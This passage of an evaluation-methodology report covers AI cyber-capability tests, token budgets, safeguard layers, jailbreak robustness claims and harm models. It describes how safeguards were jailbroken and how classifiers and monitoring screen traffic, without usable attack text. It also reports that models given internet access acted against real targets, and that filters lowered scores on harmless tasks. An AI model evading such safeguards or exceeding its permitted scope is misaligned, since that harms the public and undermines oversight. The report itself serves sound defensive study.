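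Testers usually limit a run by the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The total grows quickly because the model rereads its history at every step. If that history is 100,000 tokens long, a run of 1,000 steps uses 100 million tokens.

A model can also take in only so much text at once, and a long run soon exceeds that limit. The AISI study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used compaction, in which the scaffold replaced the older part of the history with a summary written by the model once the history passed 130,000 tokens. Without a feature like this, a model may be unable to use a large budget even if the testers allow it one.

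### The 32-step attack

The computing budget made a large difference in The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network that AISI also used to test Kimi K3. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, across four subnetworks and about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, and AISI has left a weak route for it to find. Nobody defends the network, and setting off alerts carries no penalty.

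AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports ten runs each of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, with up to 100 million tokens per run. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three times, which no model had done before. At the end of April, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had finished twice in ten runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

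AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* soon reported different results for both models. A newer checkpoint (a saved version) of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 finished in three of ten, up from two, but the post does not explain that increase.

No model finished the attack on a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have concluded that no model could finish it, when both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could with more tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the 100-million-token limit, so even that budget was too small to show the most it could do.

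Ten runs are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. The intervals below use the exact (Clopper–Pearson) method, which includes every success rate reasonably consistent with the result. For two completions in ten runs, the lower end is the success rate at which a model would have a 2.5% chance of finishing at least twice, and the upper end is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of finishing at most twice.

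| Model | Runs finished | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5, later report | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

Two completions against three is very weak evidence for Axios' headline that OpenAI wasn't far behind, though the headline may have been right. The improvement between the two Mythos Preview checkpoints could also be luck. If they were equally good, a gap of three or more completions would turn up about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided). The newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts, which is better evidence of improvement.

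The interval matters most when a model never succeeds. The claim "Opus 4.6 cannot complete the attack" goes well beyond the data, since a model that succeeds in a quarter of attempts still has about a 1 in 18 chance of failing ten in a row. AISI would have needed 72 attempts, all failures, to bring the top of the interval down to 5%. At AISI's figure of roughly $85 for a full run with Opus 4.6, 72 runs would cost about $6,100, which is not much for a developer whose release decision depends on the result.

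### Later models and a harder network

The strongest closed models have since been given a harder test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security and no planted attack route. The models had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. They worked from a Kali Linux machine, had no login details for the network and got no human help.

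GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which gives an interval of 74% to 100% for its success rate. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated fault cut a twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although AISI acknowledges that more time, more tokens or different prompts might have helped.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports medians of 73.1 million tokens, 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Astra's medians were 42.6 hours and $429. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) points out that the lower figures of 5 hours 18 minutes and $50 come from GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run. A claim that the model can take over a hardened network for $50 therefore describes the best of 12 attempts.

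Several conditions made the attack easier than AISI intended, or easier than a real attack might be. A router error let the models reach protected internal services from the start. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it worked badly in the simulation. Automated security software was running, but no person or AI was there to respond.

The models also had no internet access, which may have held them back. AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" and says a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could improve them.

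AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. But for a novice who could never break into such a network alone, the baseline is close to zero, so the model's unaided success rate roughly equals the uplift. This assumes that the novice can set up the same software, reach a similar starting point and get the model without its safeguards. The same result is much weaker evidence of uplift for an expert team, because the team might have succeeded without the model.

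Internet access is harder to include in tests than it used to be. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026), AISI gave models internet access in one cyber evaluation because an attacker would have it. In a few runs, the models acted against real targets outside the test. AISI paused its highest-risk evaluations and tightened its controls before resuming most of them around the start of October. This was the right response, but it means a safe test can leave out a tool real attackers have. Anyone comparing older results with newer ones should check whether the models could reach the internet in both.

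### What a larger budget adds

On AISI's smaller hacking tasks, success rises roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points:

success at budget T ≈ success at budget T₀ + b × log₂(T / T₀)

Here b is the gain per doubling of the token budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with Irregular, gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 percentage points over 4.6 doublings, so b is about 5.4.

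Some of the gain comes from tasks that had looked impossible. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, an amount that would deter hardly any attackers.

The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, which here means the length of task the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For the best models, the horizon is roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so the trend over the past year is about 60% steeper at the higher budget. A developer that keeps the same small budget across releases to make scores comparable will therefore tend to understate its newest model's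 abilities the most. AISI used the 2.5-million-token limit to keep scores comparable, and said the limit understates what models can do.

Extra tokens seem to help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying a stolen password on an account. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. Much biological planning may show the same pattern, since there is no quick way to check a laboratory protocol without running it in a laboratory. But HealthBench tests medical advice, so it is only weak evidence of how much a longer run would improve an attack plan.

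McFadyen and colleagues tested the effect of feedback on five sets of tasks outside cybersecurity. After each answer, they told the model either whether it was right or only that it had been saved. Allowing repeated submissions raised scores on all five, and knowing the result helped most with difficult academic questions and repairs to real software. In AISI's hacking tests, the models learned when they had succeeded. A biology test that gave models the same feedback would be much less realistic.

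One long run is also different from many short runs that use the same total number of tokens. Ten 10-million-token runs on The Last Ones would have produced no completions, because no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. With 100 million tokens per run, the newer Mythos Preview finished six times in ten. For self-contained questions, McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the budget into separate attempts was more useful.

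Irregular suggests reporting the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a run costs $85 and works one time in five, each success costs $425. This figure is high when the token budget is too small, because almost every run ends early. It falls as the model gets enough time to finish, then rises again once extra tokens only prolong runs that have already gone wrong. The lowest point is useful for a misuse-risk claim because readers can compare it with the named attacker's funds. However, the cost per success doesn't include the risk of getting caught during failed attempts.

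### When the product differs from the version tested

A developer may test a model once and then offer it for months while adding tools. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and introduced web search for it in the Claude app in March. A risk assessment of the app in February would not have covered someone using search a month later. API customers can also add tools themselves, without waiting for the developer.

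A model can change while keeping the same name, as Mythos Preview did. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report the exact version they tested, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. Developers can also state which changes would lead them to repeat the test, such as a new tool, a higher usage limit or a new checkpoint.

Falling prices can undermine a claim even if the developer changes nothing. At July's prices, AISI put a 100-million-token run at $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far through the attack, so its price is not directly comparable. But a developer that relies on attackers being unable to afford long runs should expect that argument to stop holding soon.

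### Allowing for scaffolds nobody tried

Developers can fairly object that they cannot test every scaffold, because attackers will write new ones after release and the cost of large tests adds up even when each run is cheap. AISI could not say exactly how much of the gain from long runs came from the scaffold rather than the model.

But a developer can still state which scaffold it used and allow a margin for better ones. It can estimate part of that margin from its own results. In AISI's example, a tester who stopped at 50 million tokens had a success rate of 30%. By the formula above, an attacker with ten times the budget would reach about 48%, so the tester should check whether the model would still be below the danger threshold at that rate.

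This estimate could be too high if the curve flattens, or too low if the attacker also has a better scaffold. A margin based on last year's model will probably be too small, since newer models make better use of extra tokens. If the score stopped rising well before the limit, a smaller margin is easier to defend, though only for that scaffold.

Publishing every detail of an effective scaffold could also help attackers. For sensitive details in general, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave them out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body.

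A reader can interpret a test result only if the developer reports at least the following:

- Tools: everything the model could use, such as a browser, a command line or specialist software, and any obvious tool that the testers left out.
- Network access: whether the model could reach the internet and, for a cyberattack, where it started and what access it already had.
- Scaffold: its name or a short description, including how it handles long histories and whether it tells the model when an answer is right.
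- Tokens: the limit per run, what counts towards it, any limit on time or cost, and whether the score was still rising when the run ended.
- Attempts: how many runs the testers made and how many succeeded, with an interval.
- Human help: whether anyone gave hints, corrected mistakes or chose the next step, and how skilled that person was.

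## Stating which safeguards were active

GPT-6.2 Astra took over the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network in all 12 of its runs, but the institute had disabled the model's cyber safeguards, and the public cannot use that version. The institute notes in the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results therefore don't reflect performance in public deployment. Constantin (2026) also reported that the safeguards were off in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, but someone who saw only the headline might think any ChatGPT subscriber could now use the model to take over a similar network.

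A verdict such as "this model gives attackers no meaningful help" can rest on any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model lacks the ability | Tests of a helpful-only version, with a serious effort to get the most out of it |
| Coverage | The model has the ability, but the safeguards withhold it | Tests of the deployed system, including some attempts to get round the safeguards |
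| Robustness | The safeguards hold against a named attacker who spends a named effort | A sustained attack on the deployed system by testers at least as good as that attacker |

Testing a capability claim requires a helpful-only model, because a refusal looks the same whether or not the model could have answered. A coverage claim needs some adversarial testing, because a safeguard that fails when the user asks again, as DeepSeek V4-Pro's did, withholds little.

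### One model report, three claims

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 contains all three. Like Fable 5 and Mythos 5, they are one model with different safeguards. Fable, which is for the public, has stricter safeguards in biology and cybersecurity than Mythos, which is for vetted users. Anthropic replaced both in November, but the new models follow the same arrangement, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

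Anthropic judges that the model cannot replace a world-leading specialist in work on new kinds of biological weapon. This is a claim about capability, and the experts who tested it mostly used a helpful-only version of the model.

Anthropic's conclusion that Fable 5.1 gives hackers no more help than an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, depends on the safeguards. With them off, Fable 5.1 turned known crashes in an old version of Firefox into working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts, although the test left out some of the browser's defences. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 131. Anthropic calls Fable 5.1's cyber capabilities the strongest of any model it has released.

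Both statements can be true because, when Fable 5.1's filters flag a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead on most interfaces. The filters fired consistently in Anthropic's cyber tests, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly as Opus 4.8 would have.

The conclusion about Fable 5.1 is still a little too broad. Fable 5.1's filters let anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, because Anthropic thinks this helps defenders more than attackers. On that task the user gets Fable 5.1 itself, which may well be better than Opus 4.8. "No uplift over Opus 4.8 in building attacks" would fit the evidence more closely. The comparison is also with another AI model, so it doesn't measure how much Fable 5.1 helps someone who would otherwise have no AI.

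Anthropic's robustness claim is that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. A jailbreak is a way to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic grades the severity of each one by how much ability it gives the attacker, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it.

### How each version can mislead

McCaslin and colleagues warn that when a developer publishes only the results of tests with safeguards on, the model looks less dangerous than it would be if someone found a jailbreak after release. The developer could also mistake refusals for a lack of ability, and might then relax the safeguards that had kept the score low.

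Safeguards can also lower scores on harmless work. When Fable 5 returned in July after a suspension, users complained that it had become less intelligent. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a software blog post, recounts that outside testers took only a day to trace this to a filter that was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic itself reported that safeguards lowered the score on a test of command-line work by 5.1 points, on tasks unrelated to hacking.

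Helpful-only models have flaws too. Anthropic's was an earlier snapshot of Mythos 5.1, and it still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of dangerous biology tasks. Some of its weaknesses, such as a tendency to overstate what a design could achieve, may also have been worse than in the final model. Anthropic believes that the refusals and underperformance didn't significantly affect its conclusions. That is plausible, but such flaws make a model look less capable, so they could lead a developer to conclude wrongly that it lacks an ability. A developer can address this by reporting how often its helpful-only model refused.

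Testing only an unguarded model can greatly overstate what an ordinary user could do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes tests of the model as an agent without the extra safeguards it has in production. In these tests it refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared. A reader who took this for the behaviour of the finished product would overestimate the risk. The unguarded result is still the right one for judging what someone who stole the weights would gain, or how bad a complete failure of the safeguards would be.

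Product names don't reliably identify the version tested. In the September report, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in one place and "no safeguards" in another. In a section on harmful requests, the name refers to the model accessed through the API without a system prompt. STREAM asks developers to specify which safeguards were active in each test and how the testers adapted to them, which is much safer than relying on a name.

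### The layers and where they apply

Developers use several layers of safeguards, and few surfaces have all of them.

| Layer | What it does | Where it is present | Where it is lifted or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model itself declines harmful requests | In the weights, so on every surface at first | Helpful-only versions; reduced for approved customers of OpenAI's Daybreak; removable from downloaded weights |
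| Standing instructions | A system prompt adds safety guidance | Consumer apps | The API, unless the customer writes similar instructions |
| Input and output classifiers | Separate software checks requests and answers | Hosted apps and APIs, if the developer runs it there | Relaxed for some vetted users, such as those of Mythos; absent when someone runs the weights privately |
| Account monitoring | The developer looks for suspicious patterns over time | Hosted services where the developer keeps records | Limited for customers with zero data retention; absent on private machines |
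| User vetting | The developer checks who the customer is and why they want access | Versions with looser safeguards | Ordinary chat and API accounts |
| Enforcement | The developer closes accounts, blocks new jailbreaks or withdraws the model | Hosted services | Downloaded or stolen weights |

Anthropic's September report gives a rough measure of how much a system prompt adds to safety. The company sent the model harmful requests in seven languages with the production classifiers off. The model responded harmlessly 94.67% of the time through the API with no system prompt, and 99.53% of the time with the Claude app's prompt. The failure rate was therefore about 11 times as high without the prompt. The grading was deliberately strict, and some of the failures were answers that discouraged drug use but included practical detail. Even so, a failure rate measured with the app's prompt would be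 a poor estimate of the rate through the API without one.

Anthropic's cyber classifiers work in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything that looks related to hacking to a second AI model. The second model examines the exchange, and the system uses both results to determine whether to block it.

Monitoring can catch attacks that look harmless one request at a time. VKTR, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic would keep all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms, partly to detect jailbreaks spread over several requests. OpenAI also uses monitoring to adjust refusals, and says in its model report on GPT-6 Astra that it trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A tester whose account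 OpenAI has flagged after a day of attacks may therefore get more refusals than a new attacker would for the same requests.

Adding layers helps most when they fail on different requests. Suppose trained refusals stop 90% of harmful requests and classifiers stop 95%. If the layers fail independently, only 0.5% of requests get past both. If every request that gets past the classifiers also gets past the trained refusals, 5% get through and the refusals add nothing. Testers can switch off one layer at a time to find out which case is closer to the truth.

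SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers the same underlying model with full production safeguards, with the biology classifiers disabled, and with neither classifiers nor trained refusals. In one set of requests for help evading screening, the production versions refused every time, but an early version without classifiers rarely refused. Nearly all the protection against these requests came from the classifiers, so a jailbreak that got past them would have met few further refusals.

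After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request even without classifiers. If SecureBio had tested only the production system, it would have seen every request refused and missed the weak layer.

### Who attacked, for how long, and with what result

Several tests from late 2026 are reported in enough detail to support at least a narrow robustness claim. The four below all concern Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards and come from Anthropic's September report.

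| Attacker | Effort and access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs, a contractor | About 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests, on tasks that required an attack on a published flaw | No working attack from Fable 5.1 alone and no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs, a contractor | More than 6,700 automated and manual prompts | Nothing that could serve as a weapon |
| Gray Swan's automated attacker | 24 flawed code files, and 200 harmful or dual-use questions | No working attacks; useful answers to two dual-use questions |
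| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 calls to the model, with feedback on what the safeguards blocked | About as robust as Fable 5 |

A universal jailbreak is one that works on a wide range of requests, so an attacker needs to find it only once.

Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic's review found that one was work its policy allows and that six produced no working attack. In the other four, the testers got a working attack, but only after a second, less capable model supplied the crucial steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1. It could test this by giving the same testers the same tasks with only the weaker model. Without that comparison, nobody knows whether Fable 5.1 gave the testers any uplift in those four sessions.

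Trajectory Labs' 6,500 requests provide less evidence than 6,500 independent trials would, because a tester learns from each refusal and tries something related. Gray Swan's 100 harmful questions are easier to interpret. Its attacker got useful answers to none of them, so if they are typical of harmful questions, the 95% interval for the attacker's success rate runs from 0% to about 3.6%.

AISI had more success against OpenAI earlier in the year. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including when the model was acting as an agent. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, apparently in the same test.

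The gap between six hours and 74 is weak evidence that Anthropic's safeguards are much stronger, because the testers, tasks and definitions of success differed. AISI's team may also be more skilled, and OpenAI has changed its safeguards since. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but those figures appear to measure trained refusals more than the whole system.

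Developers can also report effort as computing time. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. That is about 80 years on one chip, and few criminals could match it. But computing time measures only how hard the developer looked, so readers also need to know what the search found and whether a skilled person later found something it missed.

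AISI's figures from different models give some idea of the trend. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that the time AISI needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this kind of change as a roughly 40-fold improvement. AISI nonetheless broke every system it tested. The time also depended on the subject, with help with biological misuse taking five hours to get and other harmful content taking ten minutes. A claim that safeguards held for five hours is therefore incomplete unless the writer says what the attacker was asking for.

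A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to jailbreak. Davies found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Resistance can also fall from one version to the next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's admission that it saw such "regressions" in both models and adjusted how they handle high-risk requests. A developer should not apply an older model's robustness result to a new model without testing the new one.

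Hours of expert effort measure only how hard it is to find a jailbreak the first time. Anyone can then copy it from a forum with almost no effort. Automation may also reduce the effort of finding one, since the AI Security Institute announced in February 2026 an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### How quickly a robustness claim can go out of date

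Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, the company said that testing had found no universal jailbreaks. Someone then found a jailbreak serious enough to prompt US export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both models were available again by 1 July. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases".

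Anthropic's original statement may have been accurate. It described what the tests had found, and the new jailbreak may not have been universal. In September, the company still said that nobody had found a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5. So a jailbreak can rank below critical, the top of Anthropic's scale, and still lead a government to restrict the model. A reader who sees "no critical jailbreak" should check what the developer counts as critical.

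The 99% figure covers only one known technique. An attacker who used another technique, or tried this one enough times, could still get through.

A robustness claim can quickly become false when someone posts a jailbreak, so it needs a date, and the developer needs a way to correct it. A capability claim usually stays accurate for longer, although better elicitation may eventually reveal an ability that testers missed. Among its biological safeguards, Anthropic lists rapid responses to jailbreaks and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. Both help shorten the time between discovering a weakness and fixing it.

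### Secrecy and third-party checks

Developers have a reasonable objection to publishing all this. An attacker who knew what a classifier looks for, or which requests it tends to miss, could get past it more easily. Even disclosing that one surface lacks a safeguard could direct attackers there.

But most of what a reader needs is much less sensitive. Anthropic outlined the design of its cyber classifiers, named its testers and reported how many requests they made, without publishing a usable jailbreak. Attackers can also discover many of the safeguard layers by using the product, while readers of the model report have no practical way to find out which ones were active during a test.

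For details too sensitive to publish, a third party can examine the safeguards and attest to the result, as STREAM recommends. The attestation has to be specific about what the reviewer did, because "an independent organisation reviewed our safeguards" could mean that the reviewer spent a month attacking them or an afternoon reading about them.

SecureBio's published rules for its assessments are a good example. It asks developers for a version of the model as close as possible to the deployed one, and another without safety filters or safety training. It discloses which versions it had for each test, how long it had access, and whether the developer paid. The developer sees the report in advance and can identify confidential business information, but cannot remove results for being unfavourable. If SecureBio withholds anything, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

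Developers can apply the last rule to their own documents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), whose public version is redacted, has a section on the scope of its redactions. Even so, only someone who has seen the full text can judge whether the missing passages would change the verdict.

Private checks can also improve the safeguards. The AI Security Institute reports that its biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new ways to find universal jailbreaks. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and reported its first findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and SecureBio delivered its final report four days before the public release on 17 November.

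This schedule left SecureBio less than three weeks in total, and only a week with the updated versions. Outside testers usually depend on the developer for access, so they may hesitate to criticise it, and a developer can choose testers it expects to be lenient. Publishing the scope, the funding and any disagreements reduces these problems but doesn't remove them. An attestation also covers only the safeguards the third party saw. If the developer later relaxes a classifier because customers complain about false alarms, the old attestation no longer describes the product, even though the model's name and weights are the same.

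## Combining the conditions in one risk estimate

A developer that has tested several attackers, access routes and safeguard settings may have a dozen findings, such as a large gain for novices with safeguards off and a small one for experts with safeguards on. To choose between open weights, a public API and vetted access, it has to weigh these findings against each other. One way to do this is to convert them all into expected harm per year.

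Anterola and colleagues divide misuse into attack paths, such as phishing for passwords or ransomware against large companies. For each path:

expected harm = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm per success. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 10% succeed and each success costs $50,000, the expected harm is $5 million. The harm that AI adds is the difference from a world without it, summed over all the paths:

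added harm = sum of (N × P × h with AI − N × P × h without AI)

Uplift, U, is the change in P. If AI changes nothing else, the added harm on a path is N × U × h. But AI can also raise N, by letting criminals make more attempts, or h, by helping them reach richer victims. A trial that measures only success rates does not measure changes in N or h.

Access and safeguards come in through a multiplier, s:

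added harm under a release condition = s × added harm under public API access

For a public API, s is 1 by definition. It falls below 1 when restrictions keep attackers out or slow them down, and it can exceed 1 for open weights. Each class of attacker has its own value of s. Anterola and colleagues calculate s by multiplying the share of attackers who get access, how much of the model's ability they can use, how many requests they can make and how often they escape detection, then adding an allowance for leaks.

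### A worked example for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues apply the method to Claude Mythos Preview as if Anthropic had offered it through a public API, which it had not. They start from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world $500 billion a year, and divide that sum among ten attack paths. Then they choose values for how many extra attempts AI would cause and how many of those would succeed.

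For password phishing, the estimate assumes 80 million attempts a year without AI. It assumes that AI adds 20%, or 16 million, and that 12% of the extra attempts succeed, compared with 10% of the existing ones. At $10,000 per success, the added harm is 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000, or $19.2 billion. For ransomware against large companies, the estimate assumes that AI adds 5,000 attempts, 60% succeed and each success costs $4 million, which makes $12 billion. The 60% comes from AISI's tests on a simulated company network, which Mythos Preview completed in six of ten runs.

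The table groups the ten paths by attacker tier. "Trusted access" means an API that only vetted customers can use.

| Tier | Added harm per year, public API | s for trusted access | Added harm per year, trusted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 (phishing, common malware) | $26.40 billion | 0.001 | $26 million |
| AT2 (email fraud, small-firm ransomware) | $23.25 billion | 0.005 | $116 million |
| AT3 (attacks on large companies) | $18.00 billion | 0.009 | $162 million |
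| AT4 (attacks on hardened targets) | $0.24 billion | 0.045 | $11 million |
| AT5 (nation-state level) | $0.01 billion | 0.090 | $1 million |
| Total | $67.90 billion | | $316 million |

Under public access, the two lowest tiers account for $49.65 billion, or 73% of the total. Under trusted access, attacks on large companies make up about half of the remaining total, up from about a quarter, because vetting works best against small-time criminals. A developer that restricts access may therefore need to change which attacker it tests for.

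The same method gives $135.8 billion for open weights, where s is 2 for every tier, and $39.3 billion for an API with safety filters, where s is between 0.45 and 0.60. Since the filtered API has its own row, the $67.9 billion apparently describes an API without filters. Leading developers don't release their best models that way. The s values for the filtered API may be too pessimistic for advanced attacks, given how well Fable 5.1's safeguards held up in testing. They are more plausible for phishing, because a fraudulent email can look like an ordinary one.

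Safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public API level (1 ÷ 67.9) to bring the added harm down to $1 billion a year. The $1 billion threshold comes from California's SB 53, which applies it to damage from a single incident. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is loose, since their total is a yearly sum made up mostly of small crimes. Trusted access would keep the added harm below $1 billion, because its exposure is about 0.5% of the public level. The harm would exceed that threshold if the true multipliers were a little over three times the assumed ones.

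### Which conclusions survive a change of inputs

Anterola and colleagues chose almost all of these inputs themselves as illustrative values, and they warn against using them for release decisions without independent validation. They adjusted the ten paths to add up to $500 billion, so the large share from the lowest tiers is a modelling choice rather than a finding. They cite no source for the multipliers and set the defensive uses of AI to zero.

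The next table shows how the public API figure changes with its inputs. The rows with an 8.4% success rate are new calculations from the paper's numbers.

| Change | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| Cybercrime without AI costs $100 billion, the low end of the estimate's 90% interval | $13.6 billion |
| Cybercrime without AI costs $1 trillion, the high end | $135.8 billion |
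| Defensive AI cancels half the added harm in AT1 and AT2 | $43.1 billion |
| Defensive AI cancels all the added harm in AT1 and AT2 | $18.25 billion |
| AI-assisted attacks on large companies succeed 8.4% of the time, not 60% | $52.4 billion |
| The model never completes the simulated attack | $49.9 billion |
| $100 billion baseline, all AT1 and AT2 harm cancelled, and 8.4% success | $0.55 billion |

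Anterola and colleagues also offer an alternative to the 60%, an estimate of 8.4% that they got by multiplying the chances of success at each stage of a ransomware attack. They do not resolve the sevenfold difference. The lower figure seems at least as plausible for real companies, since nobody was defending AISI's simulated network.

The main conclusion, that public API access would add more than $1 billion of harm a year, holds under each of these changes alone but not under the last three favourable assumptions combined. It also concerns only gross harm. If defenders used AI to prevent 14% of the cybercrime that would happen anyway, they would save more than the whole $67.9 billion.

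A bigger problem is that, in the table, a model that never completes the attack still adds $49.9 billion, because the calculation for the two lowest tiers doesn't use test results. With these inputs, the $1 billion test would rule out unfiltered public access to much weaker models too, so a developer can't use it to tell whether a new model is the dangerous one. Anterola and colleagues avoid this problem in their proposed capability threshold, which depends on whether a model can complete the simulated attack and not on the dollar figures.

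The total could also be too low. It counts only extra attempts, which leaves out any gain from AI to criminals who already make phishing or ransomware attacks. If the higher success rates applied to their attempts as well, the three lowest tiers would add about $164 billion. With this omission, the gross figure isn't a bound in either direction, although Anterola and colleagues call it an upper bound because it ignores defence.

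The trusted-access result is less reliable than the public one because it depends entirely on multipliers that nobody has measured. But the calculation shows that a developer can't support a claim that vetting makes a model safe to offer without measuring how often the vetting admits a criminal, how often attackers take over approved accounts, and how often monitoring misses them.

### Nine scenarios with expert and AI estimates

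Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, were more careful about the sources of their numbers. Anterola and colleagues took the stages behind their 8.4% from this study, which they cite under the name Barrett, another of its authors. The study covers nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each scenario has a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack.

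The study splits N into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year. It splits P into the steps of the attack, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. The researchers estimated every factor for a world without useful AI, mostly from data a few years old, and then asked how each would change if attackers had a model that could solve hacking tasks of a given difficulty. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), sets out the general method.

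Nine cybersecurity experts answered these questions for one scenario, ransomware against small firms. They gave a best guess and a plausible range for each factor, discussed their reasons in a workshop and then revised their answers. A full set of answers for this scenario alone required about 50 estimates from each expert, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented experts. A human expert checked its answers for implausible values. The researchers then repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges to get a range for the total harm.

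With the best AI of late 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in phishing. It fell in espionage by states and in ransomware against large companies. Neither the least skilled nor the most skilled attackers consistently gained more from AI. In some scenarios harm rose mainly because AI brought in more attackers, and in others mainly because it raised their chance of success or the damage they did.

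The two decreases are poor evidence that AI hinders skilled attackers. The simulated experts suggested that unreliable AI tools could slow such groups down, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the averages even where they expected little change. The state-sponsored campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which Claude Code did most of the work, also makes a decrease hard to believe.

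The simulated experts may have been too cautious in general. On the one scenario that both groups assessed, their probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were much larger, in places more than ten times as large. The lack of a pattern by skill therefore rests mostly on simulated estimates that differed sharply from human ones where the two could be compared. The lack of a pattern is still a reason not to assume that a result for novices is an upper limit on what experts gain, or the reverse.

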